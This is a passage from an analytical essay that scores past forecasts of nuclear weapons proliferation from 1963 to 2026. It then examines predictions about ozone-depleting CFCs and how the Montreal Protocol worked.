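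Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management rather than export controls. Most of the later projects were in developing countries where rulers could overrule their scientists at will. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. A lack of money does not seem to explain the failures, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per head at the start ($5,520) than those that succeeded ($3,773). China was poor and in turmoil, yet it built a bomb in nine years under a general, Nie Rongzhen, who let the experts run their own work.

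Export controls and bad management probably reinforced each other, because a badly run project depends more on foreign suppliers. But controls did not stop Pakistan, whose scientists bought and copied European centrifuge technology, or North Korea, which got its plutonium from a reactor it built itself.

Refusing to sell any nuclear technology may not be the best policy. In a study of civil nuclear power, Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, finds that energy programmes give a state more technical capacity but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful. He therefore thinks analysts have exaggerated the link between nuclear power and the bomb.

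### Five countries

Sweden began military nuclear research in 1945 and planned to produce plutonium in heavy-water reactors running on its own uranium. As a neutral country it had no formal security guarantee, although its leaders had some reason to expect American help in a war. In the late 1950s the governing Social Democrats split over the bomb, and the government compromised by allowing research on protection against nuclear weapons while postponing a decision on whether to build them. The United States then offered cheap enriched fuel on condition that Sweden use it peacefully, which made the domestic reactors look like a poor investment. Some officers also came to fear that a bomb would use up the budget for aircraft. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, it had largely decided against building a bomb. Demand explains most of this case, though the American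 offer also helped by making the peaceful route cheaper.

*West Germany* had a stronger motive to build nuclear weapons but much less freedom to do so. In 1954, as part of the agreements that let it rearm and join NATO, it promised not to manufacture them on its territory. That wording left gaps, and in 1957 and 1958 its defence minister discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks. American troops and warheads were stationed in West Germany, and from 1966 a NATO planning group gave it a say in nuclear strategy. The Soviet Union wanted a non-proliferation treaty largely to bind West Germany, which signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. The alliance was the main reason West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, and the treaty made its limited 1954 promise much harder to evade.

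*South Korea* started a secret programme soon after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. President Park Chung-hee arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. After India's test, American officials paid closer attention to such purchases and warned Seoul that it was risking its reactor loans and the whole security relationship. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early in 1976. Solingen and Malnight point out that Park had adopted an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964. That strategy did not stop him from starting a weapons programme several years later, but it made South Korea more vulnerable to American threats.

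*Taiwan* began pursuing nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but continued the programme, using a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 to give up plutonium separation, but work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear energy institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor. Treaty membership did little by itself to stop the programme. It ended because the United States had good intelligence about it and Taiwan depended on American protection.

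South Africa had uranium, hostile neighbours and no protector. It developed its own enrichment process in the 1970s, and neither the loss of American reactor fuel nor the United Nations arms embargo of 1977 stopped it from building six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he took office in 1989. The government's reasons for having the bombs were disappearing as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and it wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that white leaders did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the weapons in March 1993.

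### What statistics can establish

Five cases can show that a cause had an effect in some states, but not how much it mattered overall. Many researchers have tried to measure its overall importance using data on all countries over many years. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had found significant, including measures of the threats a state faced.

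He used three methods. Extreme bounds analysis estimates a variable's effect alongside many different combinations of other variables to see whether the effect survives. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. A random forest builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and can detect when one variable's effect depends on another, such as a threat that matters only to a state without allies. Most of the 31 variables failed to explain the existing pattern well, and even more failed to improve predictions. Solingen and Malnight report that the models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

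Such poor results are unsurprising with so few events. There were almost twice as many proposed causes as weapons programmes, so reclassifying a few countries can change which causes seem to matter. The results do not prove that threats or alliances are irrelevant. Solingen and Malnight also complain that the measures are crude. For instance, a country's trade as a share of its economy does not measure whether the people in power want more trade. The causes may also have changed since 1945, a possibility Kaplow has recently studied. If so, a model that assumes a constant effect would average over periods that had little in common.

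Miller's work on sanctions shows how they can deter weapons programmes while leaving little evidence that they did. Suppose a government threatens heavy sanctions against any state that starts a weapons programme. States that fear the sanctions never start, so the government punishes only those that don't care or didn't believe the threat. Anyone who studies only the sanctions it imposed will conclude that sanctions fail.

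Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible. Before then, the United States had no sustained record of imposing such penalties, according to CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute. Miller finds that sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way.

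Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. He attributes most of the overall decline in new programmes to this deterrent. If the treaty or a general norm had been responsible, one would expect a similar decline among states that did not depend on Washington. Dependent states also tend to have American protection, but many had it before the 1970s too, so protection alone does not easily account for the change. The dissertation argues that sanctions can stop a programme already under way only if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished. Taiwan is one of his cases.

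### Whether the warnings defeated themselves

Pelopidas, Hymans and the political scientist John Mueller hold that the danger was overstated from the start. If most governments never wanted the bomb, nobody had to stop them. The rival view is that the forecasts proved wrong because the alarm they caused led to the treaty and to pressure on states not to build weapons. Its supporters have to show both that the warnings influenced policy and that the policies worked.

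American documents from the 1960s support the link between warnings of proliferation and policy quite well. McNamara made his 1963 forecasts as part of an assessment of a test ban. In January 1965, Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation urged him to seek a treaty, in a report that contains, as Pelopidas notes, one of the earliest mentions of a "chain reaction" of proliferation. That June Johnson ordered the government's arms control agency to draft a programme against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in August the United States presented a draft treaty in Geneva. Miller likewise found in archival research that fear of nuclear dominoes, in which one state's bomb leads others to build their own, motivated advances in American policy in the 1960s and 1970s.

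The forecasts were not the only motive, and historians disagree about how far the committee changed Johnson's mind. Ireland had proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, five years before Kennedy's best-known warning. The superpowers also had selfish reasons to limit the number of nuclear states. In research discussed on the academic review forum ISSF, Coe and Vaynman argue that Washington and Moscow colluded against proliferation to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. Agreement became possible in late 1966, after Johnson had given up on a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies. Moscow saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons.

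It is much harder to show that these policies had made a difference by the dates in the forecasts. By 1975, the number of nuclear states was already far below Kennedy's figures, but the treaty had been in force for only five years. West Germany had only just ratified it, and Japan had not yet done so. The American sanctions laws and the agreed rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were still to come. Most of the nuclear powers predicted for 1975 had therefore failed to appear even without the strongest controls. American alliances had been restraining some of these states, but Washington had formed those alliances well before the warnings of 1963, mainly to contain the Soviet Union.

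Miller (2021) himself supplies some evidence that demand for nuclear weapons was weak. He checked close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire them. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, when analysts became much less likely to wrongly conclude that a country intended to acquire the weapons. So by the time Kennedy gave his warning, his intelligence agencies were getting better at recognising that many capable states did not intend to build them.

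The argument that warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons helped to prevent it is stronger for the period after 1975. Fear that one state's bomb would lead others to build their own helped to produce the treaty. India's test revived that fear and led to closer scrutiny of nuclear exports and to the sanctions laws. Without these measures, South Korea and Taiwan might well have finished their bombs, and a few more states might have started programmes. But neither was on McNamara's list or among Beaton's 24 candidates, so American pressure succeeded most clearly against programmes that those forecasters had not predicted.

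## Nuclear forecasts from 1974 to 2026

After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, forecasters listed South Korea and Taiwan among the states that might do the same. About fifty states had a civilian nuclear installation by then, and many officials in Washington thought others would soon follow India.

The Under Secretaries Committee, an interagency group under the US National Security Council, warned of a "chain reaction" in which perhaps ten more states would acquire some weapons capability or set off explosions they called peaceful. It thought this especially likely if the United States reacted mildly to India's test. The American reaction was slow but not mild, since it led to common rules for nuclear exporters and to the sanctions laws of the late 1970s. The forecast was conditional and had no deadline, so it remains open. O'Shei's *Implications of Nuclear Proliferation*, a government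 study from the same period, concluded that the "nuclear club is now open for membership", which is too vague to score.

The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975) comes much closer to an inevitability forecast. It presents an analyst's views, which the agency did not adopt as its official position. Its first chapter is headed "Further proliferation seems inevitable", and the paper argued that no major power was likely to prevent more states from exploding nuclear devices. It argued that materials and technology were already too widespread for safeguards to work, and that exporters were competing so hard that a country could divert a power programme to explosives and still find a supplier. It also argued that political pressure would only persuade poorer countries that the rich were keeping something valuable from them.

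Events weakened the argument about pressure almost at once. Early in 1976, South Korea gave in to American threats and cancelled the plutonium plant it was buying from France. Later evidence has also weakened the argument about safeguards, at least for power stations. In an essay for Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs writes that the IAEA has never concluded that anyone took plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make an explosive. The agency can only report what it detects, but Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all got their material in other ways.

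The analyst named ten "threshold states" that "could conceivably" explode a device by 1985: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. South Africa had built weapons by then, and Pakistan was at or near the point of building one. The other eight never have built one, and North Korea, which later did, was not on the list. Yusuf reports this as a prediction that the ten had both the potential and the incentives, but the analyst wrote only "possibly the incentives". The chapter heading was literally correct, since three more states did get the bomb, but the argument under it implied a much larger number.

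In the same month, the intelligence agencies updated a formal estimate in *Memorandum to Holders of Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1975). The memorandum gives the earliest dates at which Taiwan, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and others could technically have a device. Like the estimates of the early 1960s, these dates reflect only ability.

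### Chains of countries

In 1977 the American analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt set out five possible chains, in which one state's bomb would lead the next state to build its own. Yusuf lists them:

- India, Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt, Syria, Libya, Israel, and even Brazil and Argentina
- Taiwan, South Korea, Japan
- Libya, Egypt, Iraq, Syria, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Iran, and then India and Pakistan
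- Argentina, Brazil, Chile, and then Venezuela
- Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia, Australia, West Germany, Italy, Spain

The chains include 22 countries. Israel already had nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device. Of the other 20, only Pakistan has built a bomb.

That score doesn't refute the idea of a chain reaction, because four of the five chains never began. Taiwan, Libya, Argentina and Japan did not build weapons, so nobody could observe whether their neighbours would have copied them. Only the chain that starts with India was tested. Pakistan followed India, but Iran, next in the chain, has not built a bomb in the half-century since. The idea was tested again in 2006, when North Korea, which is in none of the chains, exploded a nuclear device. South Korea and Japan had advanced nuclear industries and more reason for alarm than almost any other country, yet neither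 has built a weapon. Dunn and Overholt gave no date, so their forecast is technically still open after 49 years.

Other forecasters of the 1970s made similar mistakes. In 1977 Ashok Kapur, a Canadian scholar, listed nine countries that were widely seen as potential nuclear states: India, Israel, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Argentina. Of the seven besides India and Israel, only South Africa went on to build a weapon. Several commentators thought Japan was certain to build one unless the United States renewed its promise of protection.

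By 1982 Dunn had a better forecast. He expected new nuclear weapons in South Asia, South Africa and the Middle East, and thought that Japan, Brazil and Argentina would probably not build them. He was wrong only about the Middle East, where Israel is still the only state with nuclear weapons.

### The fears of 2004 and 2005

Worry about a cascade returned after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's secret sales of centrifuge technology. *The Nuclear Tipping Point* (2004), edited by Kurt Campbell, Robert Einhorn and Mitchell Reiss, collected case studies on Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its title refers to the fear that one or two new nuclear states could lead to many more. In December 2004 a panel appointed by the United Nations secretary-general warned that the treaty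 system might erode beyond repair and that a "cascade of proliferation" could follow. Neither warning had a deadline, so both could still come true, but none of the eight countries in the book has built a nuclear weapon. Syria came closest, with a secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). He did not intend the survey as a scientific poll. Among other questions, he asked how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one within 5, 10 and 20 years.

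| Period | Answers | Median forecast | Mean forecast | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, to about 2010 | 83 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 years, to about 2015 | 77 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 20 years, to about 2025 | 63 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 |

The one new nuclear state is North Korea, which first tested in 2006. It had announced in February 2005 that it already had nuclear weapons, and if respondents believed that, the right answer for every period is zero. If North Korea counts as new, the five-year forecast partly came true, and the 10-year and 20-year forecasts failed. Only three of the 63 people who answered the 20-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

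In December 2009, with the first period almost over, one of the survey's respondents wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* that its findings were pessimistic. Later writers have exaggerated that pessimism. The security researcher Todd Robinson writes in The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* that the survey predicted as many as seven new nuclear states by 2016. A few respondents expected that many within ten years, but the median forecast was four.

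The respondents had a stake in the issue. Almost four-fifths thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. Lugar had co-founded the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons. This is a reason for some caution about the numbers, but they are still worth considering because many respondents had spent their careers on the problem and knew it well.

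### Nuclear terrorism

Forecasters in the 1970s worried less about terrorists acquiring nuclear weapons than about states doing so. In 1975 a CIA analyst expected nuclear material to become easier to get, but thought that building a bomb would still be technically difficult and that a group organised enough to do it would probably use the weapon to bargain. That same year, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned against exaggerating the danger. In 1982 the economist Thomas Schelling treated nuclear terrorism as a future problem, though he considered that a government or a deposed ruler might let nuclear material leak.

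The best-known forecast made after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, he judged that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the coming decade was "more likely than not". No nuclear terrorist attack had happened anywhere by 2014, when that decade ended, and none has happened since.

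Allison, whose subtitle was *The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe*, argued that governments could stop terrorists from getting a bomb by locking up all nuclear weapons and the material for making them. Governments did part of this. They held four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, and several countries gave up their highly enriched uranium. Because governments only partly left the path Allison described, his forecast remains open under the rule for conditional forecasts.

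Even so, his estimate was probably too high. Security at Soviet weapons sites was worst in the early 1990s. Lugar describes many sites that lacked basic defences and had poorly paid guards. Yet terrorists did not get a bomb in those years. To put the chance above one half for the decade after 2004, Allison needed to show that al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons had raised the risk more than better security had lowered it. If the chance had been a constant one half per decade, the probability of no attack between 2004 and 2026 would have been about 22%, so the absence of an attack is evidence against his figure but does not disprove it.

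Allison was also one of the 85 people who answered Lugar's survey, which asked for the probability of an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world. The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and the means were 16.4% and 29.2%. Nine respondents put the five-year risk at 50% or more, while six put it at or near zero. Most thought that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

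Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, later quoted a passage on the costs and benefits of defence that uses the 29.2% figure as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. The figure is for the whole world, where the risk is larger than in any one country, so using it this way inflates the case for defensive spending. According to the same passage, the top of the range most respondents chose, 10% to 50%, would justify five times as much spending as the bottom.

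No nuclear attack took place in those ten years, but this is weak evidence against a forecast of 20% or 29%, since either figure means an attack was unlikely. The survey is much easier to fault on the number of nuclear states, because respondents gave a count that readers could compare with the outcome.

### A test of experts over 25 years

Almost all of these forecasts come from people who chose to publish them, and the gloomiest tend to become famous. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoid this problem in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They asked a fixed set of people about a fixed set of candidates, promised them anonymity, and waited for the results. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each time, they estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with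 at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates included Pakistan, Iran, Japan, Sweden and, as a single entry, any terrorist group.

Four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as experts on proliferation. To count as an expert in 1988, a forecaster had to have spent a good part of their career on nuclear weapons or strategy. In 1997, they also had to have written on the subject. The other forecasters were well-educated generalists.

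Three states declared that they had nuclear weapons during the period: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years but about India only in 1988. The answer was therefore yes for five of the 42 questions, a base rate of about 12% over 25 years.

They scored the answers mainly with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that a country has a 90% chance of going nuclear scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

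Since most candidates never acquire nuclear weapons, a person who always answers "no" scores well without knowing anything. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every candidate the base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Period | Experts | Non-experts | Always the base rate | Always no change |
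|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The experts did no better than the rules over five years, but clearly better over 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to states that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

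When experts put a chance above 50%, they raised a false alarm in 15 of 66 cases (23%), compared with 37 of 83 (45%) for non-experts. Experts also gave chances that high more often, in about 8% of their forecasts compared with about 5% for non-experts, so greater caution does not explain their lower error rate.

Experts and non-experts both slightly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Across all periods, the average forecast was 2 percentage points too high, with experts 1 point too high and non-experts 3. Over 25 years, the average forecast was 6 points too high for the whole group and 4 for the experts. The 6-point error is about half the base rate of 12%, but among 21 candidate countries it amounts to roughly one extra nuclear state. McNamara's list of 1963 and Lugar's survey were much less accurate. One reason may be that Tetlock's forecasters had to consider each country separately,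 which makes it harder to overlook that a country such as Sweden doesn't want a bomb.

One participant in 1997 said that many states could build a bomb but that "powerful forces deter them". The participant worried about South Asia, where India and Pakistan seemed close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Yusuf writes that virtually no one expected India to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998, but at least one of these forecasters did.

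The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny, with 15 experts in all, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding smaller risks up or down, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen a subject that changes slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. When they asked about changes to national borders, experts did no better than non-experts. The 66 confident forecasts are also not independent tests, because the 51 that proved right were all about India, Pakistan or North Korea.

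Defining the outcome as a declared test creates another difficulty. India had exploded a device in 1974, and Pakistan could probably have built a bomb since the mid-1980s, so two of the three changes were announcements by states that already had the ability. South Africa had weapons in 1988 but kept them secret for as long as it had them, so it counts as unchanged. North Korea was the only state to go from no bomb to a tested one. The study is good evidence that experts could tell which states were serious about nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that they could foresee a new programme.

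Tetlock and colleagues also examined whether people understand how risk adds up over time. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 1% a year becomes about 63% over a century. Most forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened, and the proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Lugar's respondents, as a group, also came close to it. Their mean estimate of 16.4% for five years implies about 30% for ten, and their ten-year estimate was 29.2%.

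In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts put it at 5%, and the others at 13%. Lugar's question covered any nuclear attack, not just use in combat, but the increase from 5% to 29% in eight years was probably due largely to the September 2001 attacks. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the 1997 forecasts, so the lower figures score better. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because nobody can know whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use. The forecasters' estimates for longer periods, about 30% by 2047 and 40% by 2097, can't be scored yet.

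### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons in December 2026. The speaker in a lecture published by Brookings (2023) said that the same nine had them in 1993. That count includes North Korea, thirteen years before its first test. If states are counted from their first tests, only Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006) have joined since South Africa disarmed.

*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by CNAS and another Washington research institute, is the most detailed recent warning. It forecasts seven trends that could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons over the following 10 to 20 years: more dangerous regional rivalries, less trust in American protection, more authoritarian leaders, stalled arms control, a smaller American share of the reactor trade, weaker sanctions, and less cooperation with Russia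 and China. The report explicitly does not predict how many nuclear states there will be, and its warning cannot be judged until at least 2030.

Brewer and colleagues' argument partly repeats the CIA study of 1975, which also predicted that competition among exporters and a weakening treaty would defeat efforts to control the spread of nuclear weapons. Only three more states have built a bomb since then, which is a reason to discount the argument. But much of the restraint since the late 1970s probably came from the threat of American sanctions and the value of American protection. If Brewer and colleagues are right that both are losing force, the past fifty years are a less reliable guide to the next twenty.

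They tested their trends on South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and the 2023 lecture assessed the same countries one by one:

- *South Korea* has the strongest public support for a bomb, and in January 2023 its president said the country might consider one if the northern threat grew. It would risk its alliance with the United States and the foreign cooperation behind its nuclear power stations, which supply 30% of its electricity.
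- *Saudi Arabia* has openly promised to match whatever Iran achieves. It has the money but is many years from having the plants and trained people, and the speaker doubted that any country would sell it a bomb or the means to make one.
- *Turkey* has a president who has called it unacceptable that some countries may have nuclear weapons and Turkey may not. A bomb would not help against Kurdish separatism, which the speaker considered its main security concern, and would endanger its trade with the West.

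Brookings also described Iran as the country most likely to become the tenth nuclear state, though "not inevitable". The United States had withdrawn in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, and by 2023 Iran was within a couple of weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors had recently reported more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, and they could not confirm where the uranium was.

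Bombing a plant can delay a programme, but it may also increase a government's desire for a weapon and make its work harder to detect. O'Shei argued after India's test that such attacks would probably be futile, because a state can hide something as small as a nuclear device almost anywhere. But he was writing about states that already had a device, and Iran has neither tested nor declared one. The forecast that Iran will become the tenth nuclear state therefore remains open. Dunn and Overholt's 1977 forecast that Saudi Arabia would come directly after Iran also remains untested.

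Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty scheduled a review conference for April and May 2026. The outcomes of past conferences are a poor guide to whether nuclear weapons will spread. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document, but no new nuclear state appeared after either.

Robinson made the opposite forecast in The National Interest, arguing that the era of nuclear proliferation was probably over because few states still had both the will and the ability to build a bomb. He said this depended on conditions staying as they were, above all on American protection of South Korea. He also counted Iran among the states firmly embedded in the non-proliferation system, a judgement that looks much less safe since the 2015 agreement collapsed.

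## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 2026

People all over the world were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before anyone suspected that they were dangerous. Manufacturers had sold them since the 1930s as refrigerants, and later as propellants for spray cans, gases for blowing plastic foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. In 1974 factories made about 800,000 tonnes of the two main types. The forecasts were therefore about whether use would keep growing and whether the world could afford to stop, unlike the forecasts about nuclear weapons, which were about who would acquire them next.

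Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would damage this layer. Their argument had four steps:

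1. CFCs hardly react with anything and do not wash out in rain, so they build up in the lower atmosphere.
2. Over many years they drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which frees the chlorine to attack more ozone.

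Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that their concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time if factories kept releasing them. Concentrations peaked at roughly three times the 1974 level, after governments had acted.

The chemistry proved correct, but for a decade nobody knew how much ozone would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Anyone following these reports in 1984 had some reason to think the problem was shrinking.

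A year later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). No model had predicted this, and the scientists who had warned about CFCs had underestimated the danger to this region. The models had left out reactions on icy clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere. These reactions turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns.

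### Forecasts of cost and growth

Most industry forecasts concerned the cost and difficulty of doing without CFCs. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby that American producers and users formed in 1980, said that CFCs were essential to goods and services worth $28 billion a year and to installed equipment worth $135 billion. These figures measured how much people used CFCs in the 1980s. They implied ruin only if nothing could replace CFCs, or if owners had to scrap their equipment at once. In fact, substitutes worked, and owners could refill old machines with stockpiled and recycled CFCs, or convert them.

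Car makers overestimated the cost of switching to a new refrigerant. *Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997) reports that in 1993 they expected the switch to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 the estimated cost was $40 to $400. Electronics firms had regarded CFC-113 as the only solvent good enough for cleaning circuit boards, but in January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced a replacement made from citrus fruit. Other manufacturers found that they could change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

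These errors are easier to understand given how little anyone had spent looking for alternatives. A refrigerator maker in 1980 had a cheap, safe fluid and no reason to buy another. The claim that no substitutes were available was nearly true then, but it was a poor predictor of what chemists would find once a law guaranteed buyers for substitutes.

World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974, partly because the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but it was rising again by the mid-1980s. In its 1987 risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected in its central case that, without new controls, use would grow by about 2.5% a year until 2050, reaching nearly five times its 1986 level. Governments agreed on controls that same year, so the forecast could not be tested.

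No prominent official or producer seems to have forecast that CFC use would grow whatever governments did. The closest claim was the industry's argument that limits in the United States alone would be pointless because foreign factories would take over the market. The argument had some basis, since world production was back near its 1974 level within a decade of the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. But much of the new demand was for foam, refrigeration and solvents, which the ban did not cover. The argument also applied only to a country acting alone, so it could equally support a treaty.

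Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that knowledgeable observers had long believed governments would never reach the agreement, because the issues were so complex and the opening positions so far apart. He did not name these observers, and he had a reason to describe his own task as hard.

The worry about poorer countries was more specific. China and India, which together had over a third of the world's people, stayed out of the treaty in 1987. Few of their households had a refrigerator and both governments meant to change that, so growth in their use of the chemicals could have cancelled out much of the cut in richer countries. This fear was also conditional, and the negotiators designed several parts of the treaty to deal with it.

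### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and its first cuts were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Negotiators agreed to these limits before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. An aircraft expedition was still measuring chlorine over Antarctica while the delegates met.

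Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they had to stop selling CFCs to those countries and stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its export market, and the loss grew with each new member. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the threat of these bans did much to make membership universal. Like the American sanctions that Miller studied in the nuclear case, the bans worked best when the threat alone was enough, which makes their effect hard to measure.

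Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. This did not persuade China and India to join the treaty. At a meeting in London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching, such as the cost of new factory machinery. They set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both increased CFC production during their grace period, then cut it. China closed its last plants for general uses in 2007.

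The first cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, because halving emissions of a gas that lasts for a century still lets it accumulate. The treaty's rules for revision mattered more. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the atmosphere and on which uses have alternatives. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for chemicals already listed, and the change binds all members without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

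Exemptions made the deadlines easier to accept. Members could keep making CFCs for uses they jointly judged essential, mainly asthma inhalers, until approved replacements were available. The treaty also exempted feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making others.

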